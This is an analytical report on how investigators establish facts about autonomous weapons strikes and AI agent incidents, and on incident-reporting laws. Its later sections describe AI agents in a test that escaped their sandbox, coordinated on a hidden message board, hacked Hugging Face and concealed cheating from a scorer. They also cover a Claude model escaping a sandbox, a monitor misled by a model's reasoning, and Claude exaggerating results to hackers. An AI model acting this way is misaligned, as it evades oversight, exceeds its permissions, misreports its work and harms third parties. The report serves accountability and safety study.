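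The agency said that the V2U could search for and select targets by itself. According to United24 Media's *Ukrainian intelligence reveals specifications of Russia’s AI-powered V2U strike drone*, the drone navigates by comparing its camera view with stored photographs of the terrain, so it would need a capable computer even if a person chose every target. Calibre Defence's *Russia’s V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* added that autonomous targeting would also depend on effective training of the drone's AI models. Investigators can judge whether the training was effective only by examining the software and testing it.

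Sources also disagree about whether anyone could fly the V2U remotely. United24 Media reported that operators could take manual control through a Ukrainian mobile SIM card, and Militarnyi's *Unboxing the V2U AI Drone* listed a two-way mobile data link. But *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (Bondar, 2026), a study for the Washington think tank CSIS, cited Ukrainian analysis that found none of the communication parts an operator would need. The analysts may have examined different versions of the drone.

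The disagreement matters because the missing radio is much better evidence than the processor. No one could have piloted a drone that had no means of receiving commands. But if every V2U carries a Jetson, investigators will find one in the wreckage whether a person or the drone chose the target, so finding it shouldn't change their estimate for that strike.

Bondar concluded that Russia had "likely" used a fully autonomous drone in combat. Besides the missing parts, her evidence was that V2Us flew where jamming blocked outside signals, coordinated in groups using visual markings, and selected targets independently. Independent target selection is the hardest of these to observe, since a drone that suddenly turns towards a truck may be following an order or a programmed route.

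Missing parts can be more decisive evidence than recovered ones. The Russian manufacturer Kronshtadt had promoted its large Orion drone as moving towards autonomy. Ukrainian specialists who examined recovered Orions found that they lacked the advanced onboard computing that autonomy would typically require, and Bondar judged the Orion to be a conventionally piloted aircraft with limited automated assistance.

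### The Zaporizhzhia strike

The strongest published case so far is a strike on a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, which killed a 19-year-old student and two men. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises the evidence that Ukrainian officials and drone experts gave The New York Times. The drone, a cheap Russian model called the Molniya, flew in a group of about six. The drones had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator, and none was transmitting radio signals.

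Investigators also found Jetson Orin computers inside the drones. The one in the drone that struck Zaporizhzhia was unencrypted, so they could view its stored terrain images and examine its code. They said the code showed which kinds of targets the drone had been trained to recognise. In their view, an operator programmed it to fly to a place such as a petrol station, where it would pick a final target, such as a propane tank, by itself.

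There are at least three possible explanations for how such a drone finds its target, and the evidence bears on them differently:

| Finding | Remote pilot | Fixed coordinates | Drone's own choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No antenna or radio signal | Very unlikely, unless commands came by cable | Expected | Expected |
| Stored terrain images | Possible | Expected | Expected |
| Software that recognises kinds of target | Possible | Unlikely | Expected |

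Some drones in the war trail a fibre-optic cable, which carries commands without a radio signal, so investigators need to check for a spool as well as an antenna. If there was no cable, they need the drone's code to tell whether it chose its target or flew to preset coordinates.

Outsiders have to take the Ukrainian experts' word for what the code does. Officials showed reporters the wreckage of two other drones, and the reporters photographed the Nvidia module in each, but the drone that killed the three people doesn't appear in the article. Ukraine is also a party to the war. It could strengthen the claim considerably by letting a foreign laboratory copy the fatal drone's memory, record a hash of the copy and run the software on test images. Even then, the laboratory would need a saved video frame or a log entry from the last seconds of the flight to show what the drone had selected. The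 Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) places the explosion near the station, which leaves open whether the drone hit its target.

If the investigators are right, a person chose the petrol station and the software chose where on the site to strike. That person had already put civilians in danger by sending an armed drone there. The phrase "fully autonomous" in the headline of Ruberry (2026), *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, obscures the person's role.

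Much less evidence supports a Ukrainian claim from the same summer. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a drone developer, said that around mid-2024 ten drones near the town of Chasiv Yar had cut their communications, searched for targets and killed Russian soldiers without human input. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) notes that Kyiv has not confirmed the test. *Вперше росіян на полі бою знищів український ШІ безпілотник* (Сизов, 2026) reports that the developers inferred the result from destroyed equipment and dead soldiers found in the area afterwards. Artillery or piloted drones could have caused the same damage, because the area was one of the most heavily contested parts of the front.

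Small Wars Journal wrote that the Ukrainian test, if confirmed, would be the first publicly reported use of fully autonomous weapons against people in combat. Axios had said nearly the same about Libya five years earlier.

### Proposals for checking human control

Gubrud and Altmann, two physicists writing for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, accepted that inspectors could not prove in advance that a weapon was unable to attack by itself. Armed forces would consider an inspection of their software far too intrusive, and they could install a different version as soon as the inspectors left. Gubrud and Altmann proposed checking each attack afterwards instead.

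Under their scheme, the control station records what the operator saw, the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and the identities of the operator and the responsible commander. The state keeps this recording. A sealed device with a public design, which they call a "glass box", computes a hash of the recording and stores it with the time of the command to attack. The hash and the time together form a "use of force identifier".

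A second glass box on the weapon records when the weapon fired and a hash of its own data. The control station sends its identifier to the weapon straight after the attack, which shows that the two were in contact. The command must also be timed before the shot, because a later command could not have caused it.

Inspectors from a treaty organisation periodically collect the identifiers, which reveal nothing about the fighting. If there is enough evidence to suspect an illegal autonomous attack, the organisation asks the state for the original recording and checks it against the stored hash.

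In Altmann's updated plan (*Verification Is Possible*, 2024), the organisation could also pick attacks at random, and it would ask for recordings only after months, when they would no longer have military value. Grounds for suspicion could include reactions too fast for a human, or a swarm that split into more groups than a plausible number of operators could control. Altmann thinks the extra cost would be negligible because armed forces already record their remotely controlled attacks.

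Random checks would catch some violations. Suppose a state has registered 10,000 attacks and the software chose the target in 100 of them. If inspectors request recordings of 100 attacks at random, they have about a 64% chance of getting at least one in which the software chose the target. But they can draw only from attacks that have an identifier. A state that wanted to cheat would use drones with no glass box, so those attacks would never be in the sample.

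Inspectors would need outside evidence of the strike, such as wreckage or video, to catch such a state. They could then ask for the matching recording, and a state without one would have to explain why it was missing. The gap in the evidence in a case like Zaporizhzhia would then become evidence of a violation, provided that the state had joined the treaty and inspectors could show whose drone it was.

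One-way attack drones, including the Kargu-2, V2U and Molniya, are a harder problem because the glass box on the weapon would usually be destroyed with it. Altmann suggests that such a weapon send its data to the control station just before it strikes, but jamming often cuts the connection at that stage. He acknowledges that these weapons need further rules and that researchers have not yet systematically studied possible methods of cheating.

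A genuine recording could also show very little human judgement. An operator who approved every target the software suggested, one second after it appeared, would still produce a valid identifier each time. Gubrud and Altmann tried to prevent this by requiring commanders to have enough information to tell fighters from civilians without relying on the machine's assessment. Inspectors could check what was on the screen and how long the operator looked at it, but they would have to infer whether the operator had really made a decision.

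The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, quoted by Altmann, was more pessimistic, calling arms control for AI-enabled weapons "currently technically unverifiable". It still recommended looking for technical means of verification. A ban on all armed drones would be far easier to check, since inspectors could look for bomb bays and weapon mounts. Altmann considers such a ban unrealistic because around 40 countries already have them.

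### The UN talks

States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers. The talks work by consensus, so a few countries can block an agreement. Altmann counted more than 100 states in favour of a binding instrument in 2024 and 10 against. By then, the main result was a set of voluntary guidelines from 2019, with no system for checking compliance.

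According to Small Wars Journal, the talks had still produced no binding rules by August 2026, and the convention's Seventh Review Conference was due in November. The journal named the United States, China and Russia as the main powers resisting new obligations, and urged Washington to seek international standards on testing and accountability instead of a ban. GIGA, a German research institute, argues instead that voluntary measures are clearly insufficient and that states need treaty obligations with verification mechanisms. Altmann found it striking that verification had played such a small part in the debate, since it had so often dominated earlier arms-control negotiations.

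### Commercial language models in military use

A company that supplies a language model may learn a lot about a weapon's software without knowing whether anyone has used the weapon. In September 2026, DroneXL reported that Anthropic said a freelance Russian team had used its coding agent, Claude Code, to build software for a swarm of attack drones. The software picks targets, including people, and no human can veto its choices.

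Anthropic could detect this because Claude Code sends its requests to a model that the company can monitor. Session records are good evidence of what a team asked for and what code it received, but they cannot show whether the team loaded the code onto a drone or whether the drone flew. If Ukrainian investigators recovered similar code from wreckage, that code and the session records could support each other.

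A supplier sees much less when the customer runs the model. Bondar found that Russian developers adapt models such as Llama, Mistral, Qwen and DeepSeek for government and military use. Anyone can download these models and run them on their own computers, so the original developers receive no record of how people use them.

Classified networks create a similar gap even when the supplier has a contract with the user. The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026) describes a dispute that began when Anthropic sought assurances that the US military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. An appeals court upheld the designation two to one in September 2026. The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability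 to influence its models was a security risk, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

Even if the Pentagon had given those assurances, Anthropic would have struggled to check them. The military controls the records on a classified network, and only people with security clearance can read them. The model's transcripts might not show whether a list of vehicles in a satellite image went into an analyst's briefing or straight into a drone's targeting software, so an inspector would have to follow the output through the military's other systems.

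In court, the government objected to a supplier that could change how its models behave. An inspector with a security clearance who could only read records would not pose that risk, though the military might still object on grounds of secrecy. For now, the Defense Department's inspector general and the congressional committees that oversee the military are better placed than the company that made the model to investigate a claim that a weapon chose its own target.

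## Computer records: the Hugging Face intrusion and other attacks by AI agents

When an AI agent breaks into a computer network, the victim may not know whose agent it was, and the developer that holds the transcripts may not know that its agent attacked anyone. In July 2026, Hugging Face and OpenAI each investigated part of an intrusion before they realised that they both had records of the same event.

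### What Hugging Face could see

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets that its users upload. Its *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) described an intrusion that staff had detected earlier that week. The attacker had uploaded a malicious dataset that ran code on one of the company's processing machines. From there, the attacker stole credentials and spread through several internal clusters of servers over a weekend.

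Staff used language models to sort through more than 17,000 recorded events. The commercial models they tried first blocked the requests, which contained real attack commands. Staff then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download), on their own machines and finished in hours what would usually have taken days.

The records showed many thousands of actions coming from a swarm of short-lived sandboxes, and Hugging Face concluded that an autonomous agent system was responsible. It did not know which model the agents used, but suggested it was either a commercial model whose safeguards someone had bypassed or an open-weight model without restrictions. Most of the agents actually ran on an unreleased model that OpenAI was testing.

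Hugging Face published a detailed timeline on 27 July, after OpenAI had come forward. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes its summary, which covers about 17,600 actions between 02:28 UTC on 9 July and 14:14 UTC on 13 July. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives the count for each day:

| Date | Actions | Main activity |
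|---|---|---|
| 9 July | 3,779 | Escaping the test environment, setting up remote control |
| 10 July | 1,135 | Reconnaissance |
| 11 July | 7,677 | Moving through servers and the network |
| 12 July | 3,892 | Internal network and source code |
| 13 July | 1,130 | Removing data, keeping access, cleaning up |

Most of this detail comes from some of the agents' logs, which Hugging Face retrieved while stopping the attack. The logs were on someone else's machine, which the agents had taken over and used as a base. The agents had full control of that machine, so they could in principle have altered the logs. Hugging Face guarded against this by matching the entries with its own platform logs, which corroborates the actions that reached Hugging Face but not those that never left the base. The total of 17,600 is a minimum because it includes only the actions that Hugging Face could recover.

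### How OpenAI recognised its own agents

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit flaws in software. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities and had tried to cut the agents off from the internet. The agents could install software only through an internal package server. Agents found they could leave messages for one another on this server, and later used flaws in it to get online.

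OpenAI acknowledged in its August 2026 technical report that it had missed earlier signs. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious network scanning. Responders traced the scanning to an ExploitGym run but advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 5 July, they discovered that agents had gained administrator control of the package server. They took the server offline and made some fixes. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, and the attack on Hugging Face followed within days.

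When Hugging Face announced the intrusion, OpenAI did not suspect its own models. It contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer, to ask whether the attacker had reached OpenAI's data. Two days later, a monitoring tool at OpenAI flagged unusual activity from agents that were attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure. This activity was not part of the Hugging Face intrusion, but while investigating it, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had stored in an outside account.

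On 20 July, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials. Hugging Face replied that it already had, and OpenAI then realised that the two companies were looking at the same incident, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026). OpenAI told the public the next day.

Three details matched. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials during its own response, it had come across the same outside storage account, and it had found the address of OpenAI's package server in its records. The credentials alone would have been fairly weak evidence, because the agents had picked up some Hugging Face credentials that were exposed on the internet, where a different attacker could also have found them. The password to the storage account had leaked publicly too. The server address is much harder to explain as a coincidence.

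Hugging Face had a good clue to the attacker's identity, but nobody could say which models had run the commands until OpenAI opened its own records. The identification might have taken much longer if the agents had left OpenAI's infrastructure alone on 19 July.

Outsiders later found more traces of the attack in Hugging Face's public repositories. *Further public evidence of the OpenAI HuggingFace attack* describes two sets of attacking accounts, which may have belonged to separate agents or to the same agents at different stages.

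### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI agreed on 29 July to let outsiders examine its side of the records. Two METR staff members, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, worked with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety. They spent six days on OpenAI's premises over three visits, the last in mid-August, and spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. METR and OpenAI published separate reports on 26 August. Neither METR nor Redwood saw OpenAI's report beforehand, and checking its claims was not part of their job.

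The two sides had agreed on seven questions. OpenAI asked for the last one.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Which models took part? | An internal research model (about 95% of the agents) and the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol (about 5%) |
| What were their instructions? | To solve ExploitGym tasks using only a specified flaw; they later received requests from other agents |
| What happened, and in what order? | Agents set up the main message board on 8 July, began the attack on 11 July and mostly stopped after many runs ended on 12 July |
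| What was their reasoning? | Mainly that Hugging Face might hold clues to how the test's automated scorer worked |
| Did they conceal their actions? | Yes, with the stated aim of fooling the scorer |
| Did separate agents collaborate? | Yes, extensively |
| Did the test contribute? | Yes, because many tasks were impossible, which pushed agents towards cheating |

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them posted over 70,000 messages and files on the message board, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% took part, though some may have done so only briefly. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments. METR sampled 30 agents at random and found that nine had at some point received work that traced back to that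 agent.

The transcripts also changed the explanation of the attack. Hugging Face had inferred from its logs that the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions. METR found that, within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answers. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and expected the scorer to reject answers obtained in the wrong way, so they looked for information about it. OpenAI's version of the test did not include that check.

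An agent looking for solutions and an agent looking for details of the scorer would search many of the same files, so Hugging Face had little chance of telling them apart. The written reasoning is much better evidence of motive, although a model can leave out things that influenced its behavior.

The evidence that impossible tasks contributed is also fairly good. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of the target programs cannot be exploited in the intended way. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board were among the hardest 22% (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). But agents with hard tasks may have run for longer and had more time to find the board. Giving similar agents only solvable tasks would be a better test.

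### How much of the evidence METR saw

METR could not search OpenAI's systems directly, so it had to request data from OpenAI. During the first two visits, METR had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. METR pointed out the gaps, and for the third visit OpenAI provided 1,196 transcripts of agents that had used the main message board. The two sets overlapped and together contained about 1,300 transcripts.

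The larger set led to substantial revisions. For example, METR had thought that a recurring term in the messages referred to a phase of the agents' work. On the third visit, it learned that the term was the name of an agent, usually the one that had handed out so many assignments.

To estimate how much was still missing, METR drew 100 messages from the board at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. It concluded that the agents in its dataset were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. Many transcripts had gaps, so its records covered a bit over 90% of that activity.

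This is enough to establish the overall pattern, but a sample of 100 can easily miss something rare. Even if METR had traced every message in the sample, up to about 3% of the board's messages (about 1,900 of the roughly 63,000 that were not files) could have come from agents outside the dataset, at the 95% confidence level. The sample also came only from the main board. Agents communicated elsewhere too, although METR's scans of the transcripts suggested that this was a small minority of the traffic.

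The chain of custody was also a problem. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator control of the system that stored it. METR saw agents try to delete messages but never succeed, and thought significant tampering was unlikely. However, it had no transcripts from 19 July, when deleting messages would have become easier. It also could not rule out falsification subtler than the small, obvious tests it had found in about 7% of the transcripts.

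The amount of material was perhaps the biggest difficulty. Many transcripts contained millions of tokens, the word fragments that language models process. If the average were only one million, the whole set would contain nearly a billion words, which would take one person more than 20 years to read at eight hours a day.

METR therefore gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which contained serious mistakes. One agent overlooked a large amount of data while drafting a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts.

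Some of the analyst agents' errors made the attackers' behaviour seem less serious than it was. In one case, an attacking agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious code change with a harmless-sounding description. The analyst agent's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. METR had a second analyst agent review the episode, and that agent suggested that the first might have made the behaviour sound too concerning, partly because other agents had approved the change.

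METR found no sign that its analysts had lied, but was not confident it would have noticed if they had. Commenters on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* asked whether METR could have used another company's models. That would have been a valuable check, since those models would be less likely to share the attackers' biases.

### Was the investigation independent?

OpenAI used its right to redact the report to withhold some details of how it had trained the internal model and to limit METR to 30 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, compared with over 100 in METR's private report to OpenAI. METR paraphrased some of the others and stated that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where noted. METR also changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone in places after feedback from OpenAI.

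Several commenters on the LessWrong version argued against calling the investigation independent, partly because OpenAI could decline to invite METR back if it disliked the result. They also objected to the narrow scope. The agreed dates ran from 26 June to 13 July, which left out the first message boards in May and the attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure on 19 July. Within those dates, nearly all the transcripts came from 7 July or later.

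One commenter thought METR should have asked for a wider scope once it saw that the coordination had begun earlier, and should have pulled out if OpenAI refused. Another participant replied that root causes were outside the agreed scope, which is true but doesn't answer the objection to the scope itself.

OpenAI's own report strengthens the critics' case. In it, OpenAI disclosed that the internal model was being trained while agents were using an earlier message board and reaching the internet. The model may have learned then to look for other agents, and METR had no opportunity to investigate this.

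OpenAI gave reasons for some of the limits. It told METR it chose 26 June because a model first gained administrator access to the package server that day, and 13 July because the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place then. METR could not run the internal model, but OpenAI said its own researchers could not either, because it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident. OpenAI had also hired outside experts, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate key findings.

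In its defence, METR said that OpenAI had been forthcoming, had shared more data when asked, and had twice invited the team back to fix problems it had raised. METR considered the exercise an excellent precedent. It also argued that it could not have done anything similar in the time available without AI analysts.

METR's own standard was considerably higher. In July, the day before it reached the agreement with OpenAI, it had published an outline of a full investigation, which The Decoder summarises. The August investigation covered only part of it:

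| METR's July outline | The August investigation |
|---|---|
| Complete transcripts, or the environments needed to reconstruct events | About 1,300 transcripts, many with gaps |
| Interviews with staff | Nine researchers |
| Running all the models involved | GPT-5.6 Sol only |
| Whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances | Out of scope |
| Whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour | Out of scope |
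| Whether the developer's planned fixes would work | Out of scope |
| Weeks or months of work | Six days on the premises |

METR had allowed for narrower initial investigations that would give the public basic facts quickly, and the August report fits that description well. Its main findings are more credible because they embarrassed OpenAI. A company using its editing rights to protect its reputation would almost certainly have removed the finding that 700 of its agents attacked another company. The restrictions do more to weaken any reassurance the report offers. For example, METR's finding that agents were trying to fool a scorer and not people applies only to the transcripts it received.

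Outside evidence soon suggested that the problem was wider. In a letter to OpenAI on 9 September, US senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) cited researchers who had found nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website. The posts came from agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's and had used the site for weeks. He asked whether OpenAI had denied METR and Redwood any information, including data about this site, and why it had given them data from such a limited period. The agents' description of themselves is weak evidence of who ran them, but OpenAI could check it against its network traffic records.

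Blumenthal's letter asking these questions did not oblige OpenAI to open its records, and the incident had not triggered existing reporting laws. Common Dreams quotes two experts, Arnold and Llerena, who said that, as far as they knew, everyone who had examined the incident had OpenAI's consent.

### Intrusions in Anthropic's old transcripts

Anthropic was the first to find evidence, in old transcripts, that its Claude models had entered the systems of outside organisations. It published a diagnosis in July 2026 and revised it in September. noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents* describes the revised diagnosis, which covers four incidents. One was an attack through PyPI, a public library of software packages, that infected 15 machines in 90 minutes.

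Anthropic concluded that bias in the models' written reasoning had misled an AI monitor. The monitor flagged 1% of the models' actions when it could read the reasoning, and about 50% when Anthropic showed it only the actions.

The flag rates alone don't show which version was more accurate, because a monitor without context may flag many harmless commands. But a gap this large means that the model's explanation can strongly influence whoever reviews the transcript. METR had a similar problem with analyst agents that adopted the attackers' point of view. An investigator could reduce this influence by having one reviewer judge the actions alone and another read the full transcript, then looking closely at the cases where they disagree.

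The reviewers would still need to know what the model had been told to do. IAPS's *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* points out that Claude Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model, broke out of a sandbox after a simulated user explicitly instructed it to. The model also did not go on to attack anyone else. A log of the escape that left out the instruction would make the episode look much more like the one at OpenAI than it was.

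Anthropic was investigating itself in all of this. It did not announce METR's standing access to the company until October.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that hackers had used Claude Code to try to spy on about 30 organisations and had succeeded in a few cases. It attributed the campaign with high confidence to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. It estimated that the AI had done 80–90% of the work, with people stepping in for a few important decisions. IAPS also describes humans directing and overseeing Claude while it carried out most of the operations by itself.

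Security researchers complained that Anthropic had published too little evidence. A report on a hacking campaign normally includes indicators of compromise, such as the network addresses the attackers used and the hashes of their files, so that other organisations can search their own logs for them. Anthropic's report included none, so outsiders could not look for traces of the campaign or compare it with the known habits of Chinese groups.

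Anthropic may have had good reasons to withhold some of this. Technical details can identify victims or warn the attackers, and the company said it had notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. But it could have given the evidence to an outside security firm and let the firm publish its judgement. Without such a review, readers had to trust Anthropic on both the link to China and the AI's share of the work. That share also depends heavily on what one counts, since an agent that sends thousands of routine commands could account for 90% of the actions while a person makes every important decision.

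Anthropic also reported that Claude sometimes exaggerated its results to the hackers, for example by claiming to have obtained credentials that did not work. An investigator would so need the target's logs to confirm any theft that appears in the transcripts. Matching the attacker's records to the victim's settled the Hugging Face case within a day.

### Cathedral's claim against Anthropic

In October 2026, researchers at Cathedral, a security startup, announced that their AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours and had reached salary records and internal messages. According to eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (2026), Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details. It denied that the agents had reached model weights (the numbers that make up a trained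 model), source code or customers' conversations. It also accused Cathedral of overstating the risk and breaking the rules of its bug-bounty programme, which pays outsiders for reporting security flaws. Cathedral replied that it had followed research standards.

We can safely conclude that the agents got in, because the two companies agreed on this despite their opposing interests. How far they got is less certain, because Cathedral stood to gain publicity from a serious breach and Anthropic had reason to play it down.

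The two parts of the dispute require different evidence. Cathedral could show a neutral examiner the records its agents had copied, and the examiner could ask Anthropic to confirm a sample. A few genuine salary records would prove that the agents had reached them. Anthropic's denial is harder to verify, because Anthropic would have to produce complete access logs for the systems that hold its models and code, and show that the agents could not have edited those logs.

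### Which records an investigator needs

Ezell and colleagues sort the possible causes of an agent incident into three groups: features of the system, such as its training; the context in which it acted, such as the task and tools; and errors in its reasoning at a particular step. All three may have contributed to the Hugging Face intrusion, and investigators need different records to check each one.

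OpenAI had trained the internal model to be persistent and to work with other agents. To find out whether this training led to the attack, an investigator would need the training records and the model itself. OpenAI moved copies of the model into restricted storage, so outsiders could still test it if the company allowed it.

The relevant records of context are the exact prompt, the sandbox settings, the list of tools and the package server logs. Forlini notes that OpenAI's report left out the prompt. METR described the instructions in general terms, but even a small difference in wording could affect whether an agent treated searching the internet as allowed.

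The agents' mistaken belief about the scorer appears only in their transcripts and messages. An investigator needs these in full, with the time of every action. OpenAI told METR that it could not reconstruct those times within the constraints of the investigation, so METR estimated them and checked its method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved.

An investigator also needs a complete list of the agents' runs, including those that seem irrelevant. METR's first set of transcripts came from a search for known signs of the intrusion, and such a search would tend to miss agents that did something nobody had thought to look for. With the full list, the investigator could review a random sample of runs to estimate how often the search missed such behavior.

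The developer should keep its logs out of the agents' reach and hash them as soon as the run ends. The victim should protect its logs just as carefully, since they are the best check on whatever the developer hands over. Many companies routinely delete old logs, so both sides would have to preserve theirs as soon as they suspect an attack.

Agents' written reasoning may become less useful to investigators. OpenAI described GPT-6 Astra, which it released on 3 September, as "less monitorable", and Blumenthal's letter cites safety researchers who warned that technical changes in the model could make investigations like METR's harder. Without readable reasoning, investigators would have to infer an agent's motive from its actions, as Hugging Face did in July when it concluded that the agents were trying to get the answers.

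## Reporting laws, subpoenas and proposals for an accident investigator

Laws can expose AI incidents by requiring developers to report them or by letting officials demand developers' records. Three US states have passed reporting laws for the most capable models. Only California's was in force when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and state officials decided that it did not apply.

### What developers have to report

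California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 all require developers to report "critical safety incidents" involving frontier models, meaning those that took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train. The three laws share one definition. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) lists four kinds of incident:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, or alters or steals them, and this leads to death or bodily injury.
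2. A "catastrophic risk" materialises and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer to subvert the controls or monitoring". This must happen "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" and must show "materially increased catastrophic risk".

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will help to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime with no meaningful human oversight; or evade the control of its developer or user. Only the fourth kind of incident can occur without harming anyone.

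The EU's AI Act uses a different term, "serious incident". Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 73 Serious Incident Reporting*, a compliance guide, summarises this as an incident that directly or indirectly leads to one or more deaths or serious damage to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious damage to property or the environment.

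Reporting deadlines and recipients also differ by jurisdiction. New York's are in the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), and Illinois's are in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, from act legal, quotes the European duty.

| | California | New York | Illinois | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 |
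| Report goes to | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
| If death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours | No separate deadline in the Act |
| Officials must review the report | Yes | Yes | Yes | No independent investigation required |

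In New York and Illinois, the reporting period begins once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has happened, so the developer cannot gain time by delaying a formal decision. California's 15 days run from the day the developer discovers the incident.

The report can be very short. A developer must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies and "a short and plain statement" of what happened. State officials must review the report, but the reporting rules don't require them to obtain logs, interview staff or otherwise test the account. New York's new office could go further because it may add follow-up duties after an incident, according to PolicyRisk's *New York S 8828*. All three states exempt the reports from public-records requests. The public will get only anonymised yearly summaries, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois.

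*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) notes that Illinois is the first state to require yearly outside audits. From 2028, an auditor with no financial interest in the developer will check whether it has followed its published safety framework, including its procedures for responding to incidents. But the audit requirement does not cover the law's separate section on incident reports, so an auditor could confirm that a company followed its procedures without checking whether a particular report was true.

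### Why California decided the intrusion did not count

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, said at a state legislative hearing on 10 August that the intrusion "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. A spokesperson for the office later said that SB 53 was not meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company.

The first three kinds of incident clearly don't fit, because nobody was hurt and the damage was far below $1 billion. The fourth is harder to rule out. In July, Arnold and Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research organisation, went through its conditions in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026). They concluded that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report, because the intrusion might meet any one of the conditions but was unlikely to meet them all.

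*Deception.* In July, Arnold and Llerena could not tell whether the agents had tried to hide their actions or had just used every available means to finish the task. In August, METR's report answered much of this question by finding that agents had concealed their cheating from the test's automated scorer. By September the two lawyers were writing that "the goal wasn't just to cheat, but to hide it", as Common Dreams quotes them. OpenAI could still argue that a scorer is not one of the "controls or monitoring" the law refers to. The barrier between the agents and the internet was certainly a control, but the agents got past it mainly by exploiting software flaws, which is not obviously deception.

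KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena's reading, which is closer to the law's text, is that the exception covers only tests designed to bring out deception against the developer. ExploitGym, the evaluation OpenAI was running, was designed to measure hacking ability.

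Arnold and Llerena thought increased catastrophic risk was the hardest condition to satisfy. Hundreds of agents had carried out a cyberattack without supervision and evaded their developer's control, which matches two of the three kinds of conduct in the definition. But someone would also have to show that the episode revealed a materially higher risk of mass casualties or billion-dollar damage. Almost any improvement in a model's abilities raises that risk a little, so the condition gives officials very little guidance.

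Snow's answer was defensible, but he gave it 16 days before METR and OpenAI published their reports. Officials often need the facts in a report to decide whether the law required one, which is the circularity that Arnold and Llerena object to.

The state would have learned little even from a mandatory report. OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly on 21 July, the day after it linked its agents to the intrusion and sooner than any of the state deadlines required. Its voluntary summary probably contained more than the law would have required. Arnold and Llerena list what the summary still lacked, including how hard the sandbox was to escape, what prompts and incentives the agents had, and whether OpenAI had seen similar behaviour before.

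### What notifying the EU led to

OpenAI notified EU authorities of the intrusion, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 GovAI policy brief by Zaheed Kara. Bastians and Herbosch argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026) that the Act required this notification but may not cover future incidents.

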